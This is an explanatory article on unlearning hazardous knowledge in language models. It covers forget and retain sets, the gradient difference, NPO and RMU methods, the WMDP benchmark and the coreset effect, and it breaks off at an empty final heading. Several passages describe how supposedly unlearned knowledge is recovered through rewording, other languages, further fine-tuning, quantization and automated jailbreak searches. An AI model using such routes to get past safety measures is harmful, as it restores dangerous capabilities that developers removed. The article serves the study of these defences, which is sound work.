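# Does unlearning hazardous knowledge reach facts outside the forget corpus?

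## What a forget set is and what it means for forgetting to reach further

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses something specific it learned and keeps the rest. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and for some years the main motive was privacy. European law lets people ask a company to delete their data, but deleting the data doesn't change a model already trained on it. Large language models brought another motive. They learn from hundreds of millions of documents, some of which contain information that could help someone do serious harm, such as dual-use virology or methods for breaking into computer systems, and they can give that information to anyone who asks.

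*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects three statements from that year in which developers acknowledged this worry. Google DeepMind wrote that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might within months reach the level at which the model gives dangerous help to novices. Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, as a precaution. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor and filter what goes in and out, but it permanently loses that control if it publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, because anyone can retrain a downloaded copy and nobody can recall it. If the weights no longer contained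 the hazardous knowledge, there would be much less to guard in either case.

The most direct way to do this is to train a new model without the unwanted documents. Retraining a large model every time someone finds a problem is far too expensive, so most methods edit the trained model instead.

### The forget set, the retain set and the objective

To remove knowledge from a model, a developer must specify what to remove, and most methods do this with examples. The forget set (or forget corpus) contains the documents or questions the developer trains the model on to make it lose that knowledge. The retain set contains text the developer uses in the same training to preserve everything else.

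In *TOFU*, for example, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained models on all 200 and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The questions about those authors are the forget set, and the questions about the remaining authors are the retain set. Since the authors do not exist, the models cannot have learned about them elsewhere.

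Hazardous knowledge is harder to define as a set of examples. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that a forget set need not come from the model's training data. A developer may write the examples from a description of the unwanted concept, and usually wants to remove the concept itself. They conclude that unlearning has to extend from the listed examples to similar ones.

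Most methods fit one template, which Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a prompt and y for a response. The first term averages a forget loss over the forget set D_f, and the second averages a retain loss over the retain set D_r. The forget loss is small when the model no longer handles the forget examples as it used to, and the retain loss is small when the model still does well on the retain examples. The developer uses λ to set the trade-off between the two. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still gives essentially the same formula and notes that current methods vary the forget loss and λ.

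Gradient difference is the simplest way to fill it in. With L for the model's average prediction error, the method minimizes

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(D_f) + L(D_r)$$

which raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The trouble is the minus sign. Prediction error has no upper limit, so the first term can go on falling forever, and the model can fall apart while it does. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. When they used the forget half of the formula alone, general performance soon dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish. Their remedy, NPO, replaces the forget loss with

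$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where the fraction compares the probability that the edited model gives to a forget-set text with the probability that the original model gave it, and β controls how quickly the pressure eases off. As the fraction approaches zero, so does the loss, and there is nothing more to gain. With β at 1, a text whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its old value pulls on the weights with about a fiftieth of the initial force. On the invented authors, where earlier methods struggled to forget 10 per cent of the data, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results at 50 per cent. A third method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activations on forget text and leaves the answers to go wrong by themselves.

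All of these methods change the model using two sets of examples, the forget set and the retain set. The formula has no term for a fact in neither set, so what happens to that fact depends on how the network generalizes from the changes. Unlearning does affect such facts. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove ten of their invented authors, answers about the other invented authors also got sharply worse, answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and answers about general world facts hardly changed. That spillover was unwanted, but a developer removing hazardous knowledge hopes that forgetting will spread to related hazardous facts outside the forget set and leave harmless knowledge intact.

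### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have been using the word "unlearning" for two different goals. Let A(D) be the model that training procedure A produces from training set D. (Strictly, A(D) is a distribution over models, since runs with different random seeds end in slightly different weights.) Untraining aims at A(D \ S), the model trained without the forget set S. Unlearning aims at A(D \ S_full), the model trained without S_full, the set of all examples in D that carry the unwanted knowledge. In both cases, the edited model should be statistically indistinguishable from its target, or nearly so.

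The two goals coincide when S equals S_full. If a user wants her records deleted, only those records have to be removed, so she needs untraining. A developer who wants a model ignorant of some class of weapons will never have every relevant document, so S is only a sample, and the method has to generalize from it to S_full. The questions that Triantafillou and colleagues list as unexplored include how large S must be relative to S_full for this to work. They also note that most existing algorithms began as untraining methods, and they leave open which of the two goals NPO suits.

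"Machine unlearning" commonly refers both to what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining and to the removal of hazardous knowledge. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes reserving the term for untraining and calling the removal of hazardous knowledge suppression or some other name. It argues that what counts as hazardous is a policy decision that no dataset settles, such as whether a model should lose only step-by-step instructions for a weapon or also chemistry that is broadly relevant to it. This seems right, and the same applies to S_full, because somebody has to decide which documents belong in it. But once that is decided, the model trained without those documents provides a definite point of comparison, which the instruction "the model should not say dangerous things" does not.

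### Why perfect untraining can leave a fact where it was

The gap between the goals comes from redundancy, and Triantafillou and colleagues describe it with two measures from earlier work. The memorization score of a training example, also called its self-influence, is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

In words: train many models with example i and many without it, and see how much more often the models in the first group get example i right. Oddities score high. If someone labels a photograph of a cat "chair", a model will reproduce that label only if it saw that very photograph. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores close to zero, because the other cats teach the model the same thing. Cross-influence is the same subtraction with a different example on the receiving end:

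$$\text{xinf}(i \to j) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_j)=y_j] \;-\; \Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_j)=y_j]$$

It measures how much the presence of example i helps the model with example j.

The effect of untraining then depends on the forget set. If its examples have low self-influence and low cross-influence, the model should not change at all, so an algorithm that returns it unchanged has untrained those examples perfectly. If self-influence is high and cross-influence is low, the model loses only the forget set. If both are high, it loses other examples too.

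Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected passages that the models could finish word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch, so the unlearning was exact. The new models still completed as many as 40 per cent of the deleted passages verbatim. The researchers found near-duplicates in the remaining data for every such passage that they looked up. A much harsher filter, which deleted any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) with a memorized passage, reduced the figure to about 1 per cent, but it removed about 31 per cent of the training text, compared with 0.05 per cent when only exact copies were deleted.

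Much of the surviving text was boilerplate from genealogy sites and study guides. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on another model, also found that many of the memorized passages were software licences and similar stock text. The 40 per cent may therefore partly reflect how often web pages repeat stock text. The problem is probably worse for facts, because two documents can state the same fact without sharing five consecutive words.

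### An invented example

Suppose the training data contain 300 documents about a dangerous technique, each stating one of 40 facts. Twenty facts are common, with 12 documents each, and twenty are obscure, with 3 documents each. Suppose also that the model learns a fact if at least three documents state it and otherwise has to guess. (Real learning is more gradual, but a sharp threshold keeps the arithmetic easy.) The developer finds 120 of the 300 documents and makes them the forget set.

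| Facts | Documents per fact | Of these, in the forget set | Left in the data | After perfect untraining | After perfect unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 common | 12 | 8 | 4 | known | gone |
| 10 common | 12 | 0 | 12 | known | gone |
| 10 obscure | 3 | 3 | 0 | gone | gone |
| 5 obscure | 3 | 2 | 1 | gone | gone |
| 5 obscure | 3 | 0 | 3 | known | gone |

The forget set mentions 25 of the 40 facts. Perfect untraining removes 15 of them. The other ten remain, even though the forget set contains 80 documents about them, because the four remaining documents per fact are enough for the model to relearn them. Untraining also leaves the 15 facts that the forget set never mentions. Perfect unlearning would remove all 40, so the algorithm would have to infer from 120 documents that the 15 unmentioned facts should be removed too.

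With the same numbers, if the developer deletes one document about a common fact, eleven are left and the model can still supply the fact, so the document has no self-influence and no cross-influence. Deleting eight at once changes nothing either. If the developer deletes one document about an obscure fact, only two are left, which is below the threshold, and the model can no longer supply the fact for any of the three documents. Both scores are then high, and untraining reaches beyond the listed text.

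In this example, the developer's discovery rate is 40 per cent of documents, and the developer has touched 62.5 per cent of the facts. Untraining removes 37.5 per cent of the facts, a share that can't be worked out from either of those numbers alone.

### Kinds of reach

Forgetting can reach beyond the forget set in several directions, and a method that manages one of them may fail at another.

At a minimum, the model should lose the same fact when it is reworded. Maini and colleagues worried that an algorithm might change a model's output only for inputs close to one particular question. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) includes paraphrases in the goal, so the edited model should behave like the retrained one on both the forget set and reworded versions of it. A method can fail at this because probabilities must add up to one, so making one sentence less likely makes other sentences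 more likely. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Li and others (2025) on gradient ascent and NPO, in which some of the freed probability went to paraphrases of the sentence the model was supposed to forget.

Other facts of the same field are further out, like the 15 in the example that no forget document mentions. The idea of a representative forget set depends on forgetting that reaches these facts too. If it doesn't reach them, a developer has to find and list the dangerous facts one at a time.

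A model may also be able to deduce a forgotten fact from facts it retains. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget "Paris is the capital of France" must also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If it retains that sentence and also knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it can infer the forgotten fact. Even perfect unlearning doesn't prevent this. Suppose two of the 40 facts in the example follow from textbook chemistry. The textbooks are not in S_full, so a model trained without S_full may still work out both facts, and under the definition that counts as success. (In the table, "gone" would then be wrong for those two.) A safety team would presumably not consider it a success, and would have to choose between accepting the deduction and removing some of the textbook material.

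Finally, forgetting may extend to other procedures. Triantafillou and colleagues mention a "ripple effect" that Zhang and others reported in 2024, where a model that has unlearned the steps for theft may also stop giving the steps for making a bomb. The proposed explanation is that different kinds of harmful answers are related. Triantafillou and colleagues count this as unlearning the ability to respond harmfully. But a model could lose its tendency to give such answers and still retain all of the underlying knowledge of chemistry.

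### Suppression and removal

How far forgetting reaches is a separate question from whether knowledge is removed or only suppressed. Knowledge is removed if it is no longer in the weights, and suppressed if it is still there but no longer appears in the model's answers. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question about biology has, in one sense, forgotten very broadly, but all of its biology knowledge may still be in the weights.

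Gradient difference and NPO both score the model's outputs, and nothing in either formula favours removal. Any change to the weights that makes the forget text less likely will do, including a shallow one. Yoon and colleagues therefore class NPO as suppression of likelihoods and methods like RMU as obfuscation. They also list ways researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material: rewording the question, asking in another language, training the model a little further, and even quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. Rounding cannot teach a model anything, so whatever quantization brings back must already have been there. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) similarly reports that in work on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for hazardous knowledge, further training often recovers what the models had unlearned,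 and substantial information may remain in the weights.

For a sense of what real absence looks like, there are the models of O'Brien and colleagues, who trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had filtered text about dual-use biology. Their stronger filter dropped about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. This is as close as anyone is likely to get, at that size, to a model trained without S_full. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text. Safeguards that developers add after training, by the same researchers' account, consistently give way within several hundred steps or fewer. (The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, which is a different problem.)

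### Where S_full runs out

But a filter only estimates S_full. *DETER* (2026) describes even refined filters as a proxy for what the model will learn from the text that stays in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents also removes harmless text. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that it may be impossible in practice to list every instance of a concept, and that a partial forget set does not determine which concept it represents. For example, fifty papers on one virus could be a sample of the literature on that virus, on virology, or on dangerous biology in general.

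They also limit the definition to cases where leaving out some well-defined part of the training data gives a meaningful model to compare against. Their example of where this may fail is edge detection, which a network can learn from almost any images. The same difficulty could well arise with hazardous know-how. Specific documents state the facts about a particular toxin, but the skill of working out why an experiment failed may come from chemistry forums, repair manuals and many other sources, so it is hard to say which documents to leave out to get a model without that skill.

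## The WMDP benchmark: unlearning from documents, testing with questions

To measure how far forgetting reaches, experts can write exam questions about a hazardous field and count how many a model still gets right after unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built the first large public test of this kind in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues also released forget documents for biology and cybersecurity, and the RMU unlearning method. The developer uses the documents to train the model to forget, then scores it on the questions, so the score falls only if forgetting carries over from the documents to the questions.

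### Where the questions and documents came from

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. For each field, they started from a threat model, an account of the steps an attacker would have to complete, and worked out what knowledge those steps would require. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

The question writers could not publish truly dangerous facts, so they wrote about knowledge close to those facts, such as precursors, neighbouring topics and components. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model which unlearns the precursor to a dangerous technique will also lose much of the technique. The benchmark therefore depends on the assumption that forgetting spreads beyond the facts in the questions. If it did not, a model could fail every question and still keep the knowledge that worried the experts.

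The forget documents for biology are papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, including those the experts used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, the researchers searched the code-hosting site GitHub for terms from offensive security, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for relevant technical detail, and kept those that scored 9 or more. Neither set contains any of the questions. Li and colleagues chose not to assume access to them because they wanted methods that unlearn a whole field from limited samples.

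A lower score therefore shows at least that forgetting carried over from running text to exam questions. For biology it may show no more than that, because the forget set may include the paper that states the answer. The cybersecurity questions are probably a better test of facts that no forget document states, because the search for forget documents did not start from the questions' sources, though some passages presumably contain answers too. But more than 1,200 of those 1,987 questions are about finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and many of them ask the model to interpret code or network traffic, which is closer to a skill than to knowledge of a fact.

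### RMU step by step

RMU, unlike gradient difference and NPO, works on the model's activations, the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer.

The developer picks a fairly early layer ℓ (the seventh in Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model) and keeps a frozen copy of the original model. The algorithm then draws a random direction u, a vector of length one, which stays fixed throughout. It runs forget text through the model and measures how far the activations at layer ℓ are from the point c·u:

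$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here M_updated(t) is the activation for token t in the model under edit, L_f is the number of tokens in the text, and c sets how far out the target lies. The algorithm also runs retain text through both copies of the model and measures how far apart their activations are:

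$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Training minimizes the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

For Zephyr-7B, c was 6.5 and α was 1,200, so the loss weighted a given drift on retain text 1,200 times as heavily as the same distance from the target on forget text. Only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ change, and a few hundred batches are enough. To unlearn two fields, the algorithm alternates between them. Neither term can go below zero, so RMU does not have the runaway loss that makes gradient difference unstable.

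The retain text was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also gathered harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text. When the two were similar, the model could relearn what it was supposed to unlearn.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives a simple explanation for why this produces wrong answers. If all forget tokens end up at the same point, the later layers receive the same input whatever the text was about, so the model has to give the same answer to different questions. Which point they end up at hardly matters. An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a "novice-like" direction. Li and colleagues switched to a random vector after finding that the gain came from the size of the activations. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), RMU still unlearned when its target was a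 vector associated with truthfulness, and the model also did better on a test of truthful answers.

The procedure trains three layers to detect text that resembles the forget set and disrupt the model's processing of it, without targeting individual facts. How far the forgetting reaches therefore presumably depends on which texts those layers represent similarly. An early layer may represent an exam question about a virus much like a paper about one.

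### Before and after

The table gives accuracy in per cent for three open models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and its virology section covers introductory, harmless material.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU virology | MMLU overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, after RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 25.9 | 57.1 |
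| Yi-34B, before | 75.3 | 49.7 | 58.6 | 57.2 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B, after RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 55.4 | 22.3 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, before | 74.8 | 52.0 | 55.2 | 50.0 | 68.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, after RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 54.7 | 34.3 | 67.1 |

Guessing gives 25 per cent. Assuming Zephyr-7B guessed whenever it didn't know an answer, unlearning reduced the share of biology answers it knew from about 52 per cent to about 8 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by one point. Three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on the same model left its raw biology score at about 44 per cent or higher and lowered its MMLU score by between 7 and 17 points.

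Less encouragingly, Zephyr-7B fell to chance on introductory virology, and its accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 65 to 45 per cent, while college biology lost only five points. Forgetting therefore spread well beyond the dangerous material to closely related topics, including harmless ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, Wikitext, which gives RMU little indication of which virology to keep.

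They also looked for signs that the model still had the knowledge. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on half the questions to pick the right answer from the model's activations. On the other half, it did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a jailbreak (a string of text that makes a model answer when it would otherwise refuse) succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, although this test used only one prompt from each field.

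This is decent evidence that the model no longer gives the answers, but much weaker evidence that the knowledge has been removed. A probe reads activations, and RMU scrambles those early in the network. The weights of the layers above ℓ never change, and a fact stored there could survive without leaving a trace in any activation after the scrambling. Li and colleagues say that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they retrained an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget documents, its accuracy came back. That experiment also can't show whether the knowledge had been removed, because it gave the model the deleted text again. However, other researchers have since recovered answers from RMU models just by rewording the questions.

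### The 122 private questions

While compiling the benchmark, the experts flagged 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues kept these as a private test. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, and RMU lowered its accuracy on both by about the same amount.

The benchmark assumes that its public questions, which are deliberately less hazardous than the knowledge they stand in for, are a good proxy for that knowledge. In this test, the model's accuracy fell by a similar amount on a sample of more hazardous questions. This offers some reassurance to a developer who only wants the model to stop answering such questions. The sample is small, though. With 122 questions and accuracy near 30 per cent, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the similarity is only approximate. The test also covered only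 one model, one method and one field.

It is much less clear whether this shows forgetting of facts outside the forget set. Li and colleagues kept the private questions out of the public benchmark, but they did not necessarily keep the underlying facts out of the forget set. The same people wrote the private and public questions, using the same threat model and drafting process, and the forget set includes papers they worked from. Some of the papers behind the 122 questions may well be in it.

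Even if none of them were, the virology result suggests a simpler explanation. A model that drops to chance on introductory virology will probably do badly on any exam question about viruses, whatever fact it tests. If so, the results on the 122 questions show only that RMU disrupts a topic, which the MMLU scores had already shown. A better experiment would leave out the papers behind half of the questions, unlearn with the rest, and compare how far accuracy falls on each half. Pal and colleagues came closer to this experiment when they later found that unlearning with about 5 per cent of the documents produces much the same scores.

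### Chemistry stayed where it was

Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. They still tested the unlearned models on the chemistry questions, and the scores show how far the forgetting spread.

Zephyr-7B answered 45.8 per cent of the chemistry questions correctly both before and after unlearning. Mixtral-8x7B lost half a point and Yi-34B about three, which is a small drop on 408 questions. The older methods lowered Zephyr-7B's chemistry score, in one case to 33.8 per cent, but that model also lost 17 points on MMLU, so its decline was general.

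Forgetting under RMU seems to depend on subject matter rather than danger. If it depended on danger, some forgetting would have shown up in chemistry, since chemical and biological weapons share a purpose. Introductory virology doesn't share that purpose, yet accuracy on it dropped to chance. Someone assembling a forget corpus therefore can't expect documents about one kind of weapon to cover another, at least with this method and with Wikitext as the retain set. Topic is also a rough guide to what will be lost by accident.

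### Scores from 2026

WMDP is still a standard test for new unlearning methods. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, propose UUE, which adds small modules to the middle layers of a model and restricts their effect to directions that retain text hardly uses. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *EvoMU*, had a language model invent loss functions, test them and refine the best ones. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, skip training and calculate one change to the weights from a formula, which takes about 12 seconds. For WMDP, their formula pushes forget text in a fixed random direction, much as RMU does, because making particular words less likely has little effect on which answer letter a model picks.

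| Model and source | Method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, Wang and colleagues | none | 64.5 | 60.8 |
| | gradient difference | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| | NPO | 48.2 | 44.0 |
| | RMU | 40.9 | 42.4 |
| | UUE | 37.0 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, Batorski and Swoboda | none | 73 | 65 |
| | gradient difference | 27 | 26 |
| | NPO | 27 | 51 |
| | EvoMU | 25 | 53 |
| Llama-3-8B, Batorski and colleagues | GROM | 29 | 55 |

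Gradient difference lowers biology accuracy to chance in both sets of experiments by reducing the model to near-guessing on everything. Wang and colleagues rightly conclude that a low WMDP score is not enough to show selective forgetting.

The RMU row differs from the results Li and colleagues reported for the same method and model, which were 31.2 per cent on biology and 57.1 on MMLU. The difference in MMLU may come from the choice of subjects, since Wang and colleagues say they focused on topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues' results for four such subjects average 58.9 per cent before RMU and 45.8 after, which is close to what Wang and colleagues report. The biology figures are harder to reconcile. For Yi-34B, Wang and colleagues' RMU scores match Li and colleagues' to the decimal on cybersecurity and MMLU, but their biology score is 51.2 per cent, compared with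 30.7 in the earlier paper. They report 45.2 for UUE, which is better than the newer RMU figure but clearly worse than the older one, so it would be rash to read steady progress into these numbers.

### When the test questions are the forget set

All of this assumes that the developer trained on documents. Suppose instead that someone uses the 1,273 biology questions as the forget set and then scores the model on the same 1,273 questions. A model that had merely learned to avoid the right letter on each of them would score at or below chance, and it might answer question 1,274 as well as ever. A model that had lost the whole field would get a similar score. The result is therefore no evidence of spread in either direction. (The invented authors in *TOFU* are a different case. There the listed questions are all that the model has to forget, so it makes sense to test on them.)

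Wang and colleagues used WMDP's documents as the forget set, so their scores test whether forgetting carries over to questions. Because the forget set was documents, they left out methods that train a model to reply "I don't know", which need a question to reply to. Batorski and Swoboda report WMDP scores of 33 and 34 per cent for two methods of that type, as do Batorski and colleagues, and *EvoMU* defines the forget set as prompts with answers. This suggests that the forget data were in question form. These scores measure whether forgetting spreads if somebody generated the questions from the documents, but not if the questions came from the benchmark itself, and it would be unwise to cite them as evidence of reach without knowing which.

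Test questions can also influence the choice of unlearning method, even if no model ever trains on them. *EvoMU* searches through 65 candidate loss functions per run and ranks them partly by how much the model has forgotten on the benchmark's evaluation. In a useful check, Batorski and Swoboda took a loss function they had found using the invented authors and applied it to WMDP unchanged. Biology accuracy fell to 33 per cent and MMLU accuracy only to 62, so the search does not seem to have depended on WMDP results.

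Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, separated training from testing more carefully. Their method uses a classifier to detect prompts on a forbidden topic. For WMDP, they trained the classifier on synthetic stand-ins and did not use the real forget set until the evaluation, so a low score would show that the classifier generalizes to questions it has not seen. But the method corrupts the embeddings of flagged prompts and leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so even a score at chance would show only that the knowledge was suppressed.

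## Unlearning with five per cent of the documents

Pal and colleagues tested how few documents unlearning needs. They unlearned with random samples of 10, 5 and 1 per cent of WMDP's forget documents, and each time the model did about as badly on WMDP's questions as it did after unlearning with every document. They call this a coreset effect, a coreset being a small part of a dataset that gives about the same result as the whole. On its face, this suggests that a developer assembling a forget corpus needs to find only one in twenty of the dangerous documents.

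### Thirty documents instead of six hundred

For each field, Pal and colleagues followed the usual practice and took the first 600 of the benchmark's roughly 25,000 articles as the complete forget set. A 5 per cent sample therefore has 30 documents and a 1 per cent sample has six. The team ran RMU and NPO on Zephyr-7B and averaged the results over five random samples of each size.

They also used more passes for the smaller samples. RMU made one pass over 600 documents, 10 over 60, 20 over 30 and 100 over six, for a total of 600 document readings in each case. NPO's schedule similarly kept the total at about 560. The amount of training therefore stayed the same, and only the variety of the text changed. With six documents, RMU needed more than 70 passes to match its result with the full set.

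The table converts their results to accuracy in per cent. The fourth column gives the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that unlearning removed.

| Field and method | Forget documents | WMDP accuracy | Above-chance accuracy lost | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, before unlearning | none | 64.65 | | 58.48 |
| Biology, RMU | 600 | 30.54 | 86% | 57.48 |
| | 60 | 27.57 | 94% | 56.66 |
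| | 30 | 27.97 | 93% | 56.69 |
| Biology, NPO | 600 | 25.89 | 98% | 52.20 |
| | 60 | 25.50 | 99% | 50.69 |
| | 30 | 27.53 | 94% | 54.12 |
| Cybersecurity, before unlearning | none | 44.49 | | 58.48 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 600 | 26.43 | 93% | 57.85 |
| | 60 | 26.04 | 95% | 57.95 |
| | 30 | 26.68 | 91% | 57.89 |
| Cybersecurity, NPO | 600 | 31.81 | 65% | 56.79 |
| | 60 | 31.79 | 65% | 56.88 |
| | 30 | 32.81 | 60% | 57.23 |

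Guessing gives 25 per cent, so Zephyr-7B started with 39.65 points of biology accuracy to lose. With all 600 documents, RMU removed

$$\frac{64.65-30.54}{64.65-25}=\frac{34.11}{39.65}\approx 86.0\%$$

of it, and with 30 random documents

$$\frac{64.65-27.97}{64.65-25}=\frac{36.68}{39.65}\approx 92.5\%.$$

The small samples clearly did no worse than the full set, but the results don't show that fewer documents work better. The 30-document runs varied with a standard deviation of 1.78 points, and there is only one figure for the full set to compare them with. RMU still did about as well with six documents, while NPO needed around 30.

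Selecting the documents by a criterion instead of at random hardly helped either. Pal and colleagues tried the ones with the largest effect on the weights, the most typical ones, and the ones the model seemed to have memorized best. The gains were mostly within the variation between random samples.

### Two explanations for the same score

Unlearning 30 papers may also have removed hundreds of related facts from the model that the papers never mention. Or the model may have learned to break down whenever a text sounds like biology. In that case the model still has all the facts, but the exam questions trigger the breakdown because they are full of biological terms.

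Both explanations predict that the score falls to chance, but their other predictions differ. If the model had lost the facts, it would still write normally about medicine, and neither an odd prompt nor training on something unrelated would bring the answers back. If the vocabulary matters instead, unlearning with a list of terms from the documents should work nearly as well as using the documents themselves, and adding one of those terms to a harmless question should be enough to make the model answer it badly.

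### Could thirty papers contain the answers?

Another possible explanation is that the samples state most of the tested facts. Pal and colleagues suspect that their result comes from redundancy. The forget documents resemble one another, so a few can stand in for the rest, and the effect might shrink a lot if the documents were unrelated. That seems likely, but the documents could repeat the same facts or only the same words. If they repeat the facts, a small sample would already cover the test, and the score could be explained without unlearning spreading to facts outside the sample.

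In biology, the papers are unlikely to contain all the answers the model lost. Assuming that the model guesses when it doesn't know, it knew the answers to about 673 of the 1,273 questions before unlearning and about 50 after RMU with 30 papers. Each paper would have to state about 21 of the lost answers on average, with no overlap between papers. With six papers, each would have to state about a hundred.

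Still, nobody seems to have checked which tested facts occur in the samples, since Pal and colleagues counted only keywords. The closest check is an appendix to *SHRED*, by Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), which compares the benchmark's correct answers with the larger forget corpus. At least one longish word from the answer appeared in the corpus for 92.9 per cent of the biology questions and 46.1 per cent of the cybersecurity questions. Many of these matches are meaningless. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches and found only one document that taught anything relevant to its question. Another match rested on the word "address", which meant a network address in the document and a memory address in the question.

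From this they estimate that the corpus teaches the answers to roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the cybersecurity questions. One hit in five is a very thin basis for a percentage, and they did not read any of the biology matches, where the share is probably higher because the question writers worked from some of those papers. But even if the true cybersecurity figure were three times as high, it would fall far short of the 91 per cent of above-chance accuracy that RMU removed with 30 documents. Hu and colleagues' own method, which targets only the least predictable words in each forget document, lowered cybersecurity accuracy by just 3 to 5 points. They conclude that RMU disrupts the model's reasoning about the whole field, whether or not the corpus taught a given answer. (Their method may also just be weak on this benchmark, which they consider outside its intended scope.)

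So the effect almost certainly reaches questions whose answers the sample never gave. What remains open is whether the model lost those answers.

### The keyword experiment

Pal and colleagues tested the role of vocabulary directly. They had a language model, OpenAI's o1, mark every word related to chemistry, biology or disease in the sampled biology documents. They then deleted the other words, leaving the marked ones in their original order, and ran RMU on the remaining text for 300 passes.

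The remaining text was no longer prose. For example, a passage about bacteria and antibiotics became a string of their names, with no indication of which bacteria resisted which antibiotics. Unlearning on these strings produced most, but not all, of the effect of unlearning on the documents at every sample size.

This is good evidence for the vocabulary explanation, but a list in its original order still places a bacterium next to the drugs it resists, so it carries traces of the facts. Shuffling the words across documents would have removed those traces and shown whether the effect persists without them.

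A random 5 per cent of the documents contained only about 14 per cent of the keywords in the full set. Pal and colleagues stress that this is much more than 5 per cent, and suggest that it helps to explain why small samples suffice. But about 86 per cent of the field's terms never appeared in the unlearning text, and the model still failed the exam. The more likely explanation is that the model responds to something broader than particular words. The layers that RMU changes probably represent an unseen virus name similarly enough to the forget text for it to be affected too. A less likely explanation is that most questions contain a few of the most common terms, which are presumably in the sample.

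### Ordinary text and ordinary questions

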